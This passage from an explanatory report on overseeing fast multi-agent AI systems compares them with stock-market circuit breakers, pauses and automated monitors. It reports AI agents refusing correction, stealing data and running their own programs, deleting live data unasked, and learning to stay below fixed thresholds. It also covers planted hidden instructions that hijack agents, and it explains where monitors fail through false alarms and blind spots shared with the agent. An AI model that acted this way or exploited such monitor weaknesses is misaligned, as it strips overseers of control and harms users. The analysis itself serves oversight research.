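Groups of agents can also make worse decisions than a single agent with the same information. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, and divided the facts so that those all four had favored the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, in Science News, describes related work by a researcher named Zou,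 whose agents tended to compromise even when they all knew which of them was the expert.

Companies still have good reasons to let agents talk to each other. When Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects, they found 266. Agents working separately found 21, but they used about a quarter as much computing and had a smaller area to search. In the area that both groups searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. But only 12 flaws appeared on both groups' lists, so a company that wants to find as many as possible will probably use both methods.

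Anthropic was testing its own models in artificial settings, and it does not say how often most of these failures occurred. The tests show that such failures can happen when copies of one model interact, but are a poor guide to how common they will be.

### How much of Moltbook was really agents?

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. It drew worldwide attention in early 2026 because agents there appeared to become conscious, start religions and declare hostility to humanity. However, people supervised much of what happened on it, which limits its use for studying unsupervised agents.

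In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from fourteen days and concluded that people were responsible for the great majority of the famous stories. Many of the agents used software that wakes them at regular intervals, so an account that posts at regular intervals is probably running by itself, while irregular gaps suggest that somebody is prompting it. By this measure, 15.3% of the active agents were autonomous. People didn't necessarily direct all the others, because an agent might post irregularly for other reasons.

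Even the autonomous agents followed human instructions of a sort, since each agent's owner wrote files that set its beliefs, personality and rules for posting (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). The paper also found that people got past Moltbook's checks on who was an agent and ran large spam campaigns. Some of their posts contained hidden instructions meant to take over any agent that read them.

Studies of Moltbook disagree about whether humans take part. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents and states that no humans do, but Li's evidence makes that hard to accept. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more careful. The busiest account it studied published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. That rate suggests automation, but the study did not verify that the accounts were not human.

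The agents on Moltbook also interacted less than you would expect from the numbers. *The Moltbook Illusion* finds that only about 1% of the links between commenters and the agents they commented on were mutual, compared with 20% to 30% in human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes agents reacting in parallel more than conversing. Feedback loops therefore had little chance to form. On the board at OpenAI, by contrast, agents assigned work and built on each other's results.

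Volume alone is therefore a poor sign of danger. At 10 seconds an item, the fourteen days of Moltbook posts and comments would take about 1,870 hours to read, nearly ten times as long as the messages at OpenAI. A supervisor who went by message counts would have watched Moltbook instead of the more dangerous network at OpenAI.

### Faster agents, and more of them

Language-model agents are slower than trading systems, and people usually had hours or days to act in these cases. They lost track because there was too much to read or because the messages and their significance were hard to understand. In AI Village, the problem was that the agents did not accept the correction. A faster reaction by the person in charge would have helped in almost none of these cases.

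Faster inference (running a trained model to produce output) would leave people less time to respond. At Hugging Face, the agents took eleven and a half hours to go from stealing data to running their own programs. At ten times the speed, they would have taken 69 minutes. Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30. Those two steps could take an hour, which is well within eleven and a half hours but only just within 69 minutes.

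The real speed-up would probably be smaller than the gain in inference speed, because agents also wait for other computers. If they spent half of the eleven and a half hours waiting, a tenfold gain in inference speed would cut the total only to a little over six hours. But competition will push agents to get faster, particularly in marketplaces that reward the quickest reply.

Adding agents makes it harder for people to read everything they write, even if no agent gets faster. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched used the main board. If 12,000 had used it and written at the same rate, the reading time would have risen from 194 hours to about 1,940, and the number of readers needed from five to nearly 50. The number of pairs of agents that could influence each other would have risen a hundredfold, from about 720,000 to 72 million. Anthropic, which sells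 agents, thinks it plausible that agents will interact with each other more than people interact with people or with agents, before anyone knows how to make this go well.

Who owns the agents may matter as much as how many there are. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share rules, and systems with no central authority. The Hugging Face incident belongs to the first group, the easiest to control, because OpenAI ran all the agents, held their records and could switch them off once it understood what was happening. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to 50 companies, each company would have held the records of about 24 agents and would have had to persuade the other 49 companies that something was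 wrong.

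## Do pauses, delays and kill switches give people enough time?

Once people know that something is wrong, they can stop the machines while they think. US stock exchanges have had rules for this since 1988, and several researchers want similar rules for AI agents. The exchanges' pauses usually last only minutes, which is long enough for staff to carry out a rehearsed plan but rarely long enough to find the cause of a problem. A pause can help even if nobody uses it to think, because conditions may have improved by the time the machines resume. The first difficulty with AI agents is that often nobody could order a pause.

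### How each measure works

| Measure | What triggers it | What stops | Time it gives people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | a share index falls 7% or 13% below its last close | all US share trading | 15 minutes |
| Price band | a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | trading in that share | at least 5 minutes |
| Rate limit | a system sends too many orders or requests | the excess | none directly, but events unfold more slowly |
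| Check before an order | an order breaks a limit on price, size or total holdings | that order | as long as its owner wants |
| Kill switch | a person or program decides to use it | one firm's or agent's activity | until someone restarts it |
| Waiting period | an agent asks to do something irreversible | that action | a period fixed in advance |

Exchanges introduced the market-wide halt after the crash of October 1987 and have struggled to set its trigger, as the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) recounts. The early triggers were falls of a fixed number of points in the Dow. The halt first took effect on 27 October 1997, after a fall of 350 points, or only 4.5%. Exchanges then raised the first trigger to 10%, so the halt did not take effect during the 9% fall of 6 May 2010. Under rules the SEC approved in 2012, trading stops for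 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The two shorter halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m.

*Limit Up-Limit Down Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) describes how price bands, which apply to individual shares, worked in their first years. A computer averaged a share's price over the previous five minutes, and no exchange could execute a trade too far from that average. The limit was 5% for most large companies and 10% for most others, and it doubled near the start and end of the day. If the cheapest offer to sell fell to the bottom of the band, buyers had 15 seconds to take it. If they didn't, the share's main exchange halted trading in it everywhere for five minutes, then reopened trading with an auction. Price bands block trades at extreme prices, whereas an earlier rule halted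 trading in a share only after such a trade, so one mistaken trade could trigger a halt.

A rate limit caps how often a system may act. In Anthropic's experiment with a shared job queue, capping each program at one request a second instead of 30 would have cut the 2.4 million requests to about 80,000. The queue would have filled 30 times more slowly, though nobody would have had more time to judge a particular request.

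Before an order is sent, checks can compare it with limits that the owner has set. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) counts the checks that brokers added under the SEC's 2010 rule among the market's recent improvements. Such a check could have stopped Knight Capital's router almost immediately. But each firm's checks cover only its own orders, so they cannot detect when a hundred firms are selling at the same time.

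A kill switch is simple to build, but deciding when to use it is hard. The fault in Knight's router cost about $102 million every ten minutes. If switching the router off for ten minutes would have cost $1 million in lost business, staff should have done so as soon as they saw more than about a 1% chance that it was faulty. The $1 million is invented, but the real figure would have to be far higher to change the conclusion. Few people can reason like this while losses mount, so a firm has to agree beforehand how much suspicion justifies a shutdown. A kill switch also leaves work half done, so Knight would still have owned the shares it had bought by mistake.

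With a waiting period, an agent that asks at noon to delete a database might have to wait until noon the next day. If the deletion goes ahead when nobody responds, the wait protects the owner only if someone reads the notice, and Knight's staff ignored their warning e-mails. If the request lapses instead, the rule amounts to human approval with a deadline, which brings back approval fatigue.

### 1,278 pauses in one morning

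The price bands faced their first severe test on 24 August 2015, after a fall in Asian shares spread to other markets. Exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times that day. According to Financial Advisor, they usually did so fewer than ten times a day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports that 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose units trade like shares, an average of more than three each. About 80% of such products had no pauses.

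The value of an exchange-traded fund (ETF) depends on the prices of the shares it holds, and on the morning of August 24, 2015, many of those shares were not yet trading on their main exchange. NYSE opened shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Traders who used a five-minute pause to work out what a fund was worth therefore lacked many of the prices they needed. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* found that the pauses came from a surge in trading and a shortage of traders willing to take the other side. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), the fund industry's trade body, noted that some securities paused again within a minute of reopening.

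The reopening rules made this worse. Most of the pauses were on NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many funds. It limited how far the price in a reopening auction could be from the last trade, to between 1% and 5% depending on the price of the security. Suppose a fund worth $50 has dropped to $40 and paused. With a 2% limit, it can reopen at no more than $40.80. Buyers willing to pay $50 then push the price to $42.84, the top of a 5% band, and trading pauses again. The fund needs three more pauses after the first, including this one, to get back to $50. The recovery therefore takes about 20 minutes, and the fund is paused for nearly all of that time.

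Something like this seems to have happened on a large scale. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, reports that 60% of the day's pauses hit securities that were rising from their lows. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* quotes the SEC's finding that NYSE Arca's reopening auctions left many orders unmatched. NYSE Arca concluded that its limits had been too narrow and proposed widening them to between 3% and 10%, according to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2015).

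The market-wide halt did not trigger. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), whose main findings are reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, reports that the S&P 500 fund SPY was down 7.8% at its lowest, while the official index never showed a fall of more than 5.2%. The index used prices from each share's main exchange, so it counted NYSE shares at Friday's closing price until NYSE opened them. If half of an index by value has fallen by 8% and the other half is counted at old prices, the index shows a fall of 4%. The halt therefore depended on an index that was slowest to register a fall when trading was most disorderly.

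People outside the exchanges gained little time from these pauses. InvestmentNews quotes a financial adviser whose clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening. He had placed orders to sell if prices fell by 15%, but the sales went through at about 30% down. Another adviser recognised the crash and tried to buy, but prices recovered before he could type his orders.

*Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2017) describes a fix to the rules for trading pauses that the SEC approved in January 2017. Other exchanges had been free to resume trading ten minutes after a pause began, even if the main exchange was not ready. Under the amendment, they must wait for the main exchange unless it has a technical fault, and nobody may resume without a price band in place. The exchanges expected this to reduce repeat pauses. The change also means nobody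 can know in advance how long a pause will last.

### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide halt had its first real test under the 2012 rules when the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States. The times below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote at the SEC's request.

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Time since opening | S&P 500 at the close |
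|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 4 minutes 13 seconds | down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 5 minutes 44 seconds | down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 1 second | down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | nearly 3½ hours | down 5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly in each of the four halts, and all of them were trading again within 30 minutes of the halt ending. But exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 options trades that went through after the halts had begun.

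People were also prepared. Before each halt, exchange staff and regulators had joined a conference call that stayed open until everything was trading again. They had time to do this because the news developed slowly. Before the first three halts, share index futures had already fallen overnight to their own limit, which gave staff hours of warning. Everyone also knew why prices were falling. The halts therefore show that 15 minutes is enough to manage a crisis whose cause is public. They are weak evidence of whether it would be enough in a case like Knight's, where staff did not know the cause.

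It is less clear whether the halts calmed the market. The Working Group concluded that they appeared to have calmed it without causing harm. Its members came from the exchanges that run the halts, with advisers from large trading firms and fund managers. The SEC agreed that the halts did not seem to have caused harm, but found the evidence that they had calmed the market "not conclusive". Halts come at extreme moments, which tend to be followed by milder ones anyway, and nobody can observe the same morning without the halt for comparison.

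### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Critics have long feared that the prospect of a trading halt causes the fall the halt is meant to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. If the market is down 6.5% and trading will halt at 7%, anyone who needs cash today has a reason to sell now. Their selling pushes the market closer to the threshold, and others follow.

Researchers disagree about whether traders rushed to trade before the March 2020 halts. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. It also found that prices steadied afterwards, although Investment Executive notes that the same study found wider gaps between buying and selling prices after the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the 7%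 threshold, but it also cites NYSE's report that the market stayed near that threshold for much of the day on three of the four days.

The episode is a poor test of either view. On three of the days the market reached the threshold within six minutes of opening, so it is hard to distinguish a rush to sell from the effect of the bad news itself. 18 March was the only day when the market approached the threshold slowly enough for a magnet effect to be easy to see.

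China's stock market circuit breaker seems to have pulled prices towards its own threshold in January 2016. The new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell by 7%. The Trade reports that the breaker triggered on its first day, 4 January, after weak manufacturing figures. It triggered again on 7 January, closing the market for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

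After the first halt in China, traders knew that a further fall of only two percentage points would lock them in until the next day. In the United States in October 1997, the second trigger was about two and a half points beyond the first, and prices reached it soon after trading resumed. In March 2020 the gap was six points, and prices never reached the second trigger. These three episodes are consistent with narrow gaps being dangerous, but they had different causes and can't prove it. They suggest that traders fear being locked in for a day much more than for 15 minutes.

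### What a pause does when nobody acts

In an earlier example, two agents enlarged an error by 1% every tenth of a second. A five-minute pause stops the growth, but the error starts growing again if both agents then carry on as before. Suppose the exchange reopens with an auction that halves the error. The agents bring it back to its earlier size in 70 rounds, or seven seconds. The pause has a lasting effect only if it changes how the participants respond to one another, for example by bringing in enough new buyers that each round shrinks the error.

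An auction during a trading pause can help even if nobody diagnoses the problem. It gives traders who are too slow for a fast market time to place orders, and it lets slow data feeds catch up. The five-second stop in the E-Mini on 6 May 2010 may have worked this way.

Price bands offer some evidence of the same effect. Moise and Flaherty report that most shares that hit the edge of their band moved away from it within 15 seconds, so no pause followed. Fifteen seconds is hardly long enough for a person to assess a company, so programs probably did most of the trading that moved prices back. After full pauses, prices tended to return to within the earlier band, which suggests that a temporary lack of orders had often caused the trouble. But exchanges later cancelled no fewer trades under the bands than under the rule the bands replaced. Pauses became rarer for large companies and more common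 for small ones.

### Circuit breakers for AI agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind propose circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents buy services from one another. They worry that many agents of limited ability could together become as capable as one very advanced system without anyone noticing.

The proposed circuit breakers would respond in steps. If agents suddenly began to deal with each other much more often, or one group took over an unusual share of computing power, the market would first raise fees or limit request rates for those agents. If that failed, it could pause all non-essential activity. Hammond and colleagues also suggest forcing unstable groups of agents to pause.

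Fees can act as a mild speed limit. At a tenth of a cent per request, the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's experiment would have cost $2,400, or about $20 for each job accepted. An agent instructed to save money would have had a reason to send fewer requests. Tomašev and colleagues suggest very small taxes of this kind but acknowledge drawbacks.

A pause under this proposal would last until people had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it, whereas a stock market halt has a fixed length. A faulty system would therefore not restart just because 15 minutes were up. But people would be under pressure to classify problems hastily, since every agent's owner loses money during the pause. Explaining the flash crash took months, and no market would stay closed that long.

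Tomašev and colleagues also expect advanced agents to learn a fixed threshold and stay just below it. If the limit is ten transactions a second, a thousand agents could each make nine and together produce 9,000 a second without triggering anything. The researchers therefore want thresholds that change and that participants can't see. Hidden thresholds should also weaken the magnet effect, because people can't rush to sell before a threshold is reached if they don't know where it is. But owners couldn't test their agents against hidden thresholds, whereas US exchanges and brokers regularly rehearse their halts.

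### What exchanges have that open networks lack

US shares trade on many exchanges, but central computers combine the prices and calculate one set of bands for all of them. Each share has a main exchange that decides when it reopens. Exchanges record times precisely enough to establish that a halt began at 9:34:13 and to cancel the options trades that came later. They agree on which signal counts as danger, although that signal failed in 2015. The law lets regulators and exchanges halt all trading at the same time.

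A company that runs all its own agents could have most of this, although OpenAI lacked a signal that its staff recognised as a warning. So could agents from several companies on one platform, if the platform's rules provided for it. Reid and colleagues conclude that each organisation has less control as its agents move beyond its own systems and onto the open internet.

Tomašev and colleagues largely assume this problem won't arise. Their agents would operate in a market sealed off from the internet or connected to it only through monitored gateways. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner in a central register. They say their framework is meant more for future networks than for today's.

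On the open internet, one substitute for a central halt would be a compulsory delay in the payment and contract systems that agents use. The delay would always apply, so it would not need a danger signal, but an agent could avoid it by paying another way. A second substitute would be to monitor the whole population of agents for unusual patterns. Monitoring could provide a danger signal but not the power to act on it, and somebody would have to persuade thousands of owners to share their data.

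Stopping even a single agent is harder than halting trading in a share, because the agent may have handed parts of its task to other agents, which carry on after it stops. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want systems that track every delegated task, and procedures for resuming safely if the stop was a mistake.

### Objections

Halts can trap people in losing positions. Someone who has borrowed to buy shares may need to sell them that day to repay the loan. This objection is weak against a short halt, because a seller who can't find buyers is trapped even without one, and on 6 May 2010 some sellers received only one cent a share. It is much stronger against a rule like China's that closes the market for the day. A halt could also catch an AI agent halfway through a deal, when it has paid for something but not received it, so a well-designed circuit breaker would let agents complete or cancel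 deals in progress.

Halts can also push activity elsewhere. Until 2015, NYSE had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a volatile share, but other exchanges could keep trading it normally. Moise and Flaherty note that this could cause prices to differ between exchanges and add to the uncertainty. The exchanges responded by applying price bands across all of them. AI agents can move more easily than share trading can. When OpenAI rebuilt the server that held its agents' first message board, the agents had a new one within days. A pause that covers only one platform may therefore shift the trouble to places with less monitoring, although it can still slow the trouble down if the agents need time to regroup.

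A general halt stops defenders along with everyone else. On 24 August 2015, the price bands repeatedly interrupted buyers who were bringing prices back up. Nadig expected the SEC to reconsider whether the bands should restrict rises as well as falls. But a rule that restricted only falls would not have stopped shares from selling for $100,000, as some did in 2010. A pause on AI agents could likewise stop a security program from disconnecting infected computers while an attacker outside the paused market carried on.

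Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity from a pause and tie each agent's permissions to a registered role. A security agent could then keep isolating computers but could not start buying things. This seems workable if the exempt roles are few and narrow, though attackers would have a strong reason to take over an exempt agent.

Someone must also run the register and the pause. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture these central controls and disable them or use them against others. Stock exchanges limit such abuse by publishing the thresholds that trigger a halt, so anyone can check whether a halt followed the rules. Keeping the thresholds secret would remove that protection unless an independent body could inspect them.

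## Can automated monitors take over from people?

Pausing fast machines gives people time to think, but nobody can use the machines while they are paused. The alternative is to let them run and have other machines monitor them. For routine actions by AI agents, automated monitors already seem to catch more problems than people who have to approve every step. Automated monitors are much less useful when harmful events are very rare, or when a monitor tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it checks.

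### The case for automating oversight

People cannot review everything that large numbers of agents do. Even the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to use AI to read what the agents had written. An opinion article published by Mondaq argues that the most advanced agents are now too opaque, too fast and too entangled with unknown outside systems for any person to follow and act in time, and that only another machine can keep up. It compares machine monitoring to factory safety systems, which turn events that nobody could follow into warnings that people can act on. The article proposes moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would keep the jobs that don't depend on quick reactions, setting limits in advance and judging patterns afterwards.

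People are also bad at reviewing actions one by one. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask its users for permission by default, and they approved 97% of its requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one permission request, partway through a coding session, was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests, whereas the automated check did not get worse.

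Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had little at stake because the code was not theirs. Someone protecting their own database would probably do better than the testers, but they would have to do more than six times as well to match the automated check.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some plan rejections are probably matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention when an agent asks them rarely and about something they care about.

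### Rules, unusual patterns and AI reviewers

Fixed rules are the simplest kind of monitor. Claude Code's rules let the agent read files and edit them inside the user's project without further checks, because reading changes nothing and users can review the edits later. Rules like these are fast and predictable, but they cover only what somebody thought of beforehand.

Anomaly detection compares what a system is doing with what it normally does. For example, Reid and colleagues suggest checking the data that one agent passes to another for implausible values. Anomaly detection can reveal problems that nobody foresaw. However, the unusual behaviour it flags is often harmless, and it misses harmful behaviour that has become routine.

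A third kind of monitor is an AI model that reviews another model's actions before they happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage version. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

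Some monitors look at a whole sequence of actions because, as OpenAI found, steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result that nobody would approve. The company reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused internal use of a long-running model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. It added monitoring of whole sequences before restoring limited access.

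Agents that pass work to each other need extra checks. When one agent hands a task to another, the task looks to the second agent like an instruction from the user. Anthropic therefore checks each task at the handoff, and checks the second agent's record when the results come back. This works when one company can see both agents. For agents that belong to different companies, *Regulating AI Agents* proposes that a central body, such as the European Union's AI Office, pool the information that companies already report to regulators. That could help people judge patterns afterwards, but periodic reports arrive far too late to stop a fast feedback loop.

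### A thousand alarms a day

Suppose agents have a million interactions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.99}{10 \times 0.99 + 999{,}990 \times 0.001} \approx 1\%$$

The monitor raises about 1,010 alarms a day, and about 1,000 of them are false. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes about 84 hours of work a day, which requires ten or eleven people working eight-hour shifts.

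When harm is this rare, the checking workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. Cutting that rate to 0.01% would save about 75 hours of checking a day, while catching the last 1% of harmful interactions would add only one real alarm every ten days.

Anthropic published its reviewer's false alarm rate, measured on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions, and its miss rate, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The table applies these rates to the million hypothetical interactions.

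| Monitor | Harmful interactions caught, out of 10 | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of checking a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% | 84 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 9.3 | 85,000 | 0.01% | about 7,100 |
| Anthropic's filter and second look | 8.3 | 4,000 | 0.2% | about 330 |
| Monitor that catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 1.6 |

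The second look cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. That 17% is only nine of 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic avoids most of the manual checking by sending blocked actions back to the agent instead of to a person. If each retry takes ten seconds, 4,000 false alarms use about 11 hours of machine time and hardly any human time. This works because wrongly blocking one command does little harm, but even one false alarm a day would be too many for a monitor that can halt a whole market.

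Reid and colleagues recommend sorting actions by risk, much like the action envelope described earlier, so that people review only the risky or irreversible ones. If one alarm in 20 involves something irreversible, the 84 hours shrink to about four. This works only if the sorting is right, because a harmful action that the system labels low-risk never reaches a person.

A second monitor could also check the first one's alarms. If it confirms nearly all the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones, people are left with about 20 alarms a day, half of them real. But if the two monitors tend to make the same mistakes, the second might confirm half of the false alarms, leaving people with about 500.

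### Shared blind spots

Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

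Buying the monitor from a different company gives limited protection against shared errors. Sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and about seven on the second. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

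Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A company that uses a small, cheap model to watch a more capable agent should expect extra false alarms.

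The 60% figure covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often a monitor would approve an agent's mistake. If a monitor were wrong about half of the questions an agent gets wrong, and gave the same wrong answer as the agent in 60% of those cases, it would approve 30% of the agent's mistakes. If it were wrong about only a tenth of the questions the agent gets wrong, it would approve 6%.

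*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) captures both effects by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one of them is wrong. This share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four pairs of models answering the same set of questions. Companies should therefore test an agent and a monitor together before relying on the monitor. But both studies measured answers to test questions, and a monitor that judges whether an action is allowed may fail in other ways.

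People can also miss the commands that a monitor misses. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that it let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the monitor missed seem to have been harder for people to spot as well, although six cases are too few to say how much harder.

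### When people rely on the monitor

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who stop forming their own view of a task and so miss the system's mistakes. Like approval fatigue, this can go unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails.

The conditions in the false-alarm example are ideal for this, because each reviewer would check about 96 alarms a day and only about one would be real. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time. If reviewers recognised only 13.6% of the real alarms, the rate for testers in Anthropic's experiment, they would stop about 1.3 of the 10 harmful interactions, even though the monitor had flagged 9.9. This estimate is pessimistic, because an alarm should make people more careful than an ordinary permission request does. But staff do fail to act on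 real alarms. In June 2026, OpenAI staff let a test continue after a monitoring tool had raised an alert.

Reid and colleagues propose a limit on how many cases each reviewer handles. If the queue grows beyond that limit, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Under this rule, the monitors don't fully preserve the agents' speed, because some cases still need a person and reviewers can handle only so many.

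Another suggestion is to plant known errors among the cases to see whether reviewers catch them. In the example, 50 planted cases a day would raise the share of alarms that deserve a response from 1% to almost 6%, and would take about four hours to check. Reviewers would then have more reason to stay alert. Organisations can also reserve some decisions for people, so that they keep the skills they need to judge the machine.

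### Who checks the monitor?

A second monitor can check the first, but then someone has to check the second. People could instead inspect a random sample of the interactions that the monitor let through, but this hardly works when harm is rare. Suppose the monitor in the example really catches only half of the harmful interactions, so it misses five a day. Someone who inspects 1,000 unflagged interactions a day will find a missed one about every 200 days, so an organisation could wait most of a year before learning that its monitor was bad. If the monitor catches 99%, the inspector will find a missed one about every 27 years.

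Planting errors is a much faster way to test a monitor. If an organisation slips 100 known harmful cases into the stream, a monitor that detects 99% of such cases should catch about 99, and one that detects half should catch about 50. But this tests only for kinds of harm that somebody has already imagined. Agents can also learn to work around a monitor, so a good result on old cases may not last.

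Outside testers can look for failures that the developer has missed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's monitor by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then improved the monitor, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in a second round of tests. That round included some attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement probably did not come only from fitting the monitor to known attacks.

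### Results in use

The evidence from real use is encouraging but comes mostly from the companies that sell the monitors. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which people approved the actions and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

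Users chose which kind of oversight to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also leaves out any harm that Anthropic's safety systems failed to flag. If those systems miss the same kinds of harm as the monitor, the comparison will overstate how well the monitor works.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of hidden instructions planted in web pages and other material to hijack agents that read them. With the automated check on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so this result is little evidence of how well the check works. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because OpenAI's own automated reviewer cut the success rate from about 19% to about 6%, stopping roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

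Monitors do much worse on harder tests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which Anthropic's monitor missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had allowed. The test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so this is not a typical miss rate, and the account is second-hand. But it fits Anthropic's own report that in most of its monitor's misses, the monitor identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it delete that work's history.

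Clearer limits from the people in charge should therefore prevent some of these misses. Anthropic now lets organisations define actions that the monitor must never approve, even if a user asks for them. It still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

### What EU law asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, lawmakers have postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as some used in education or the courts, which leaves out many AI agents.

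*Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14 assumes people can understand what an agent is doing as it happens and can halt or reverse its actions, and that this control is hard to achieve with agents. If people can't do these things, a company could provide the required stop button without giving anyone a realistic chance to use it well.

How serious this problem is depends on what "effectively" means. Article 14 expressly mentions tools that help people oversee a system and doesn't require a person to approve every action, so an automated monitor that warns a person and lets them stop the agent might be enough. But the person must be able to understand the system and interpret its output, which is difficult for someone who sees only the alarms. Technical standards due in late 2026 may settle part of this question, though they come from a body whose members are mostly from industry.

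The Act requires less of the organisations that use these systems. They must assign competent people to oversight, follow the maker's instructions and suspend the system if serious risks appear. According to the paper, it isn't clear that they must set up the more complex oversight measures that the maker recommends. They also have a reason not to, because oversight costs money and reduces the independence that makes agents worth using.

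## Who gains when rivals run at different speeds?

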